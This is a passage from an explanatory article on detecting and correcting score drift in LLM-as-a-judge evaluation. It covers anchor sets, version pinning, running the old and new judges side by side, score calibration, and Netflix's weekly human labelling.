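Stored scores also make the baseline exact, which it wouldn't be in practice. If a judge's scores vary when it repeats a task, one pass through the anchors gives a slightly wrong average. A monitor that runs long enough will flag that error as drift, so a company should have the judge score each anchor several times at the start.

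### Why the anchors must react first

The main monitor uses the same judge as the anchors. When the judge becomes stricter, new answers get lower scores and the main monitor may sound an alarm, even though the product hasn't changed. If the anchors show the change in the judge too late, the company will blame the product.

Li demonstrated this by lowering the judge's scores by 0.25, with a window of 50 items. On HelpSteer2, with 200 anchors and re-scoring after every fifth item, the change showed up in the anchors after a median of 120 items, and every verdict was correct. With 50 anchors and re-scoring after every twentieth item, it took a median of 420 items, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

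A company can re-score more often or wait longer before attributing a change in scores to the product. In the HelpSteer2 test with the stricter prompt, widening the window from 50 items to 300 raised the number of correct verdicts from 91 to 110 out of 120. The extra wait is trivial for a chatbot that answers thousands of questions an hour, but could last weeks for a specialist medical product. Re-scoring after every fifth item costs about 20% as much as having the main judge score every new answer.

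A more lenient judge can't trigger the main monitor, which checks only for falling scores, but it can hide a real decline. If the product gets worse by 0.05 and the judge becomes more lenient by 0.05, the average stays flat. The anchors can still reveal that the judge has changed.

### What fixed anchors miss

An anchor alarm shows that the judge has changed, not that it has got worse. In the worked example, a gap of 0.55 means the judge scored answers 0.10 higher than people did. At a gap of 0.50, its average matches theirs, so the update that caused the alarm may have improved the judge.

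The human scores aren't needed to detect the change, because they stay fixed and any movement in the average gap comes from the judge's scores. They do make the gaps less variable by accounting for differences in anchor quality, and they show whether the judge moved toward or away from the human scores.

The judge may no longer be able to do its job even if no alarm goes off. If all the anchors came from the 2024 model, an unchanged judge will keep giving them the same scores, even if it can't grade the 2026 model's answers, which may be better than any of the anchors.

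Anchors can also give a poor estimate of how much drift affects other answers. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on a larger set of proposals. The two versions placed 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the larger set.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. These differences nearly cancel, so a monitor that tracks only the average gap could miss a large change in the judge. Li's method also combines all topics, which makes it slow to detect a change limited to, say, coding questions.

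Human labels on anchors also become outdated. If preference drift makes people stricter, then measured against the old labels, a new judge that follows current standards will appear to have moved away from human judgment, while an old judge that never adapted will appear stable.

### Pinning a version

The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to pin the judge, which means using one exact version of the model with the same prompt and settings. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommends this and advises against ever combining scores from different versions.

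Pinning prevents most judge drift but keeps the judge's existing weaknesses. It also depends on the supplier. During Sunkavalli's study, the project lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 on its hosting service after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. Several model names on the service were aliases that the provider could redirect to another version.

A company can avoid this risk by storing an open model on its own computers, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* did for its three main comparisons. It would still have to replace the judge eventually, and would then need a way to connect the old and new scores.

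### Running the old and new judges together

The company can connect the old and new scores by running both judges on the same answers before it retires the old one. Measuring the difference this way requires extra judge calls but no new human labels. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays under both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts. The fifth, a 19-point shift between Opus versions, needed about 100 essays.

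*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a check of about 200 judge calls, with three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half of the answers the same score, or barely separate good answers from bad ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the two judges' rankings differ more than repeated runs of either judge? If so, score the old answers again or keep the old judge.
3. Do they disagree about which side of the cut-off more than 10% of answers fall on? If so, adjust the new scores.

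The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, and later tested the diagnosis on only two other pairs of models. On the full set of proposals, the second question would also flag the Qwen upgrade, which they describe as mainly a shift in scale. The questions are useful, but a company should choose its own thresholds.

To adjust scores, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, recommend matching the judge's average and spread to those of human scores on 32 anchors:

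adjusted score = human average + (human SD / judge SD) × (score − judge average)

If people's scores average 7 with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and the judge's average 5 with an SD of 2, adjusting the judge's scores to match people's average and SD changes a 3 to a 6 and leaves a 9 at 9. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the adjustment can't make the judge better at ranking them.

Züfle and colleagues applied their adjustment to voice calls in which people booked or changed flights. The adjustment reduced the average distance between different judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. But most judges were no better at predicting which call people preferred than a rule that always picked the shorter call.

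In Sunkavalli's study, calibration worked better for averages than for individual essays. Switching the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make a group of students appear to decline by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, though any one calibration was typically off by 6.6 points. But when Nova Lite's scores were used to decide which essays reached 600 points, 57% of the decisions were wrong before calibration and 26% were still wrong after it.

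A company that has kept its old answers can have the new judge rescore them all instead of converting scores. This can be cheap for short texts; Sunkavalli, for example, made about 110,000 judge calls for roughly $460. The new judge may be less accurate on old answers, which Singh and colleagues measure as BackCompatibility, so the company should check a sample against human labels. If the judge compares two answers, the company has to repeat the comparisons because there are no scores to adjust.

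### Replacing anchors a few at a time

Anchors must be updated to include answers from newer models. Replacing them all at once would break the connection with earlier scores, so a company can replace them in batches. With 200 anchors, it might retire 50 every three months and add 50 of the current model's answers with new human labels. The current judge scores the new anchors before it changes, and the 150 that remain let the company compare scores across periods.

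Small errors build up along this chain. If each connection has a typical error of 6.6 points, as in Sunkavalli's calibrations, and the errors are independent, four connections together have a typical error of about 13 points. Keeping a small set of anchors permanently would allow a direct comparison with the first judge. Li leaves open when and how to refresh anchors.

Netflix collects new labels much more often. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks short messages explaining why Netflix recommends a title. During tests, at least three people labelled about 300 messages a week, with extra weight on new titles. The judge's rate of agreement with the majority label could be no more than two standard deviations below the human raters' average. For example, if three raters agree with the majority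 label 96%, 92% and 88% of the time, the average is 92%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the judge must reach at least 84%.

This standard allows for weeks when messages are hard to judge. It also becomes easier to meet when raters are careless, because their disagreement widens the permitted range. The judge passed every weekly check during a five-week trial, so the automatic update process never ran. Netflix keeps the previous rubric in case it needs to undo an update.

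Fresh labels cover current messages, which fixed anchors can't do. But because the messages change every week, a fall in agreement could mean that the judge has changed or that the new messages are harder for it. Re-scoring a fixed set as well would help separate these explanations.

The weekly reviews also revealed problems that did not show up in the agreement scores, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultures. When a problem recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. After a revision, the raters and the judge could agree as often as before even though both now apply a different standard. To measure that change, people would have to relabel some of the old messages under the new guidelines.
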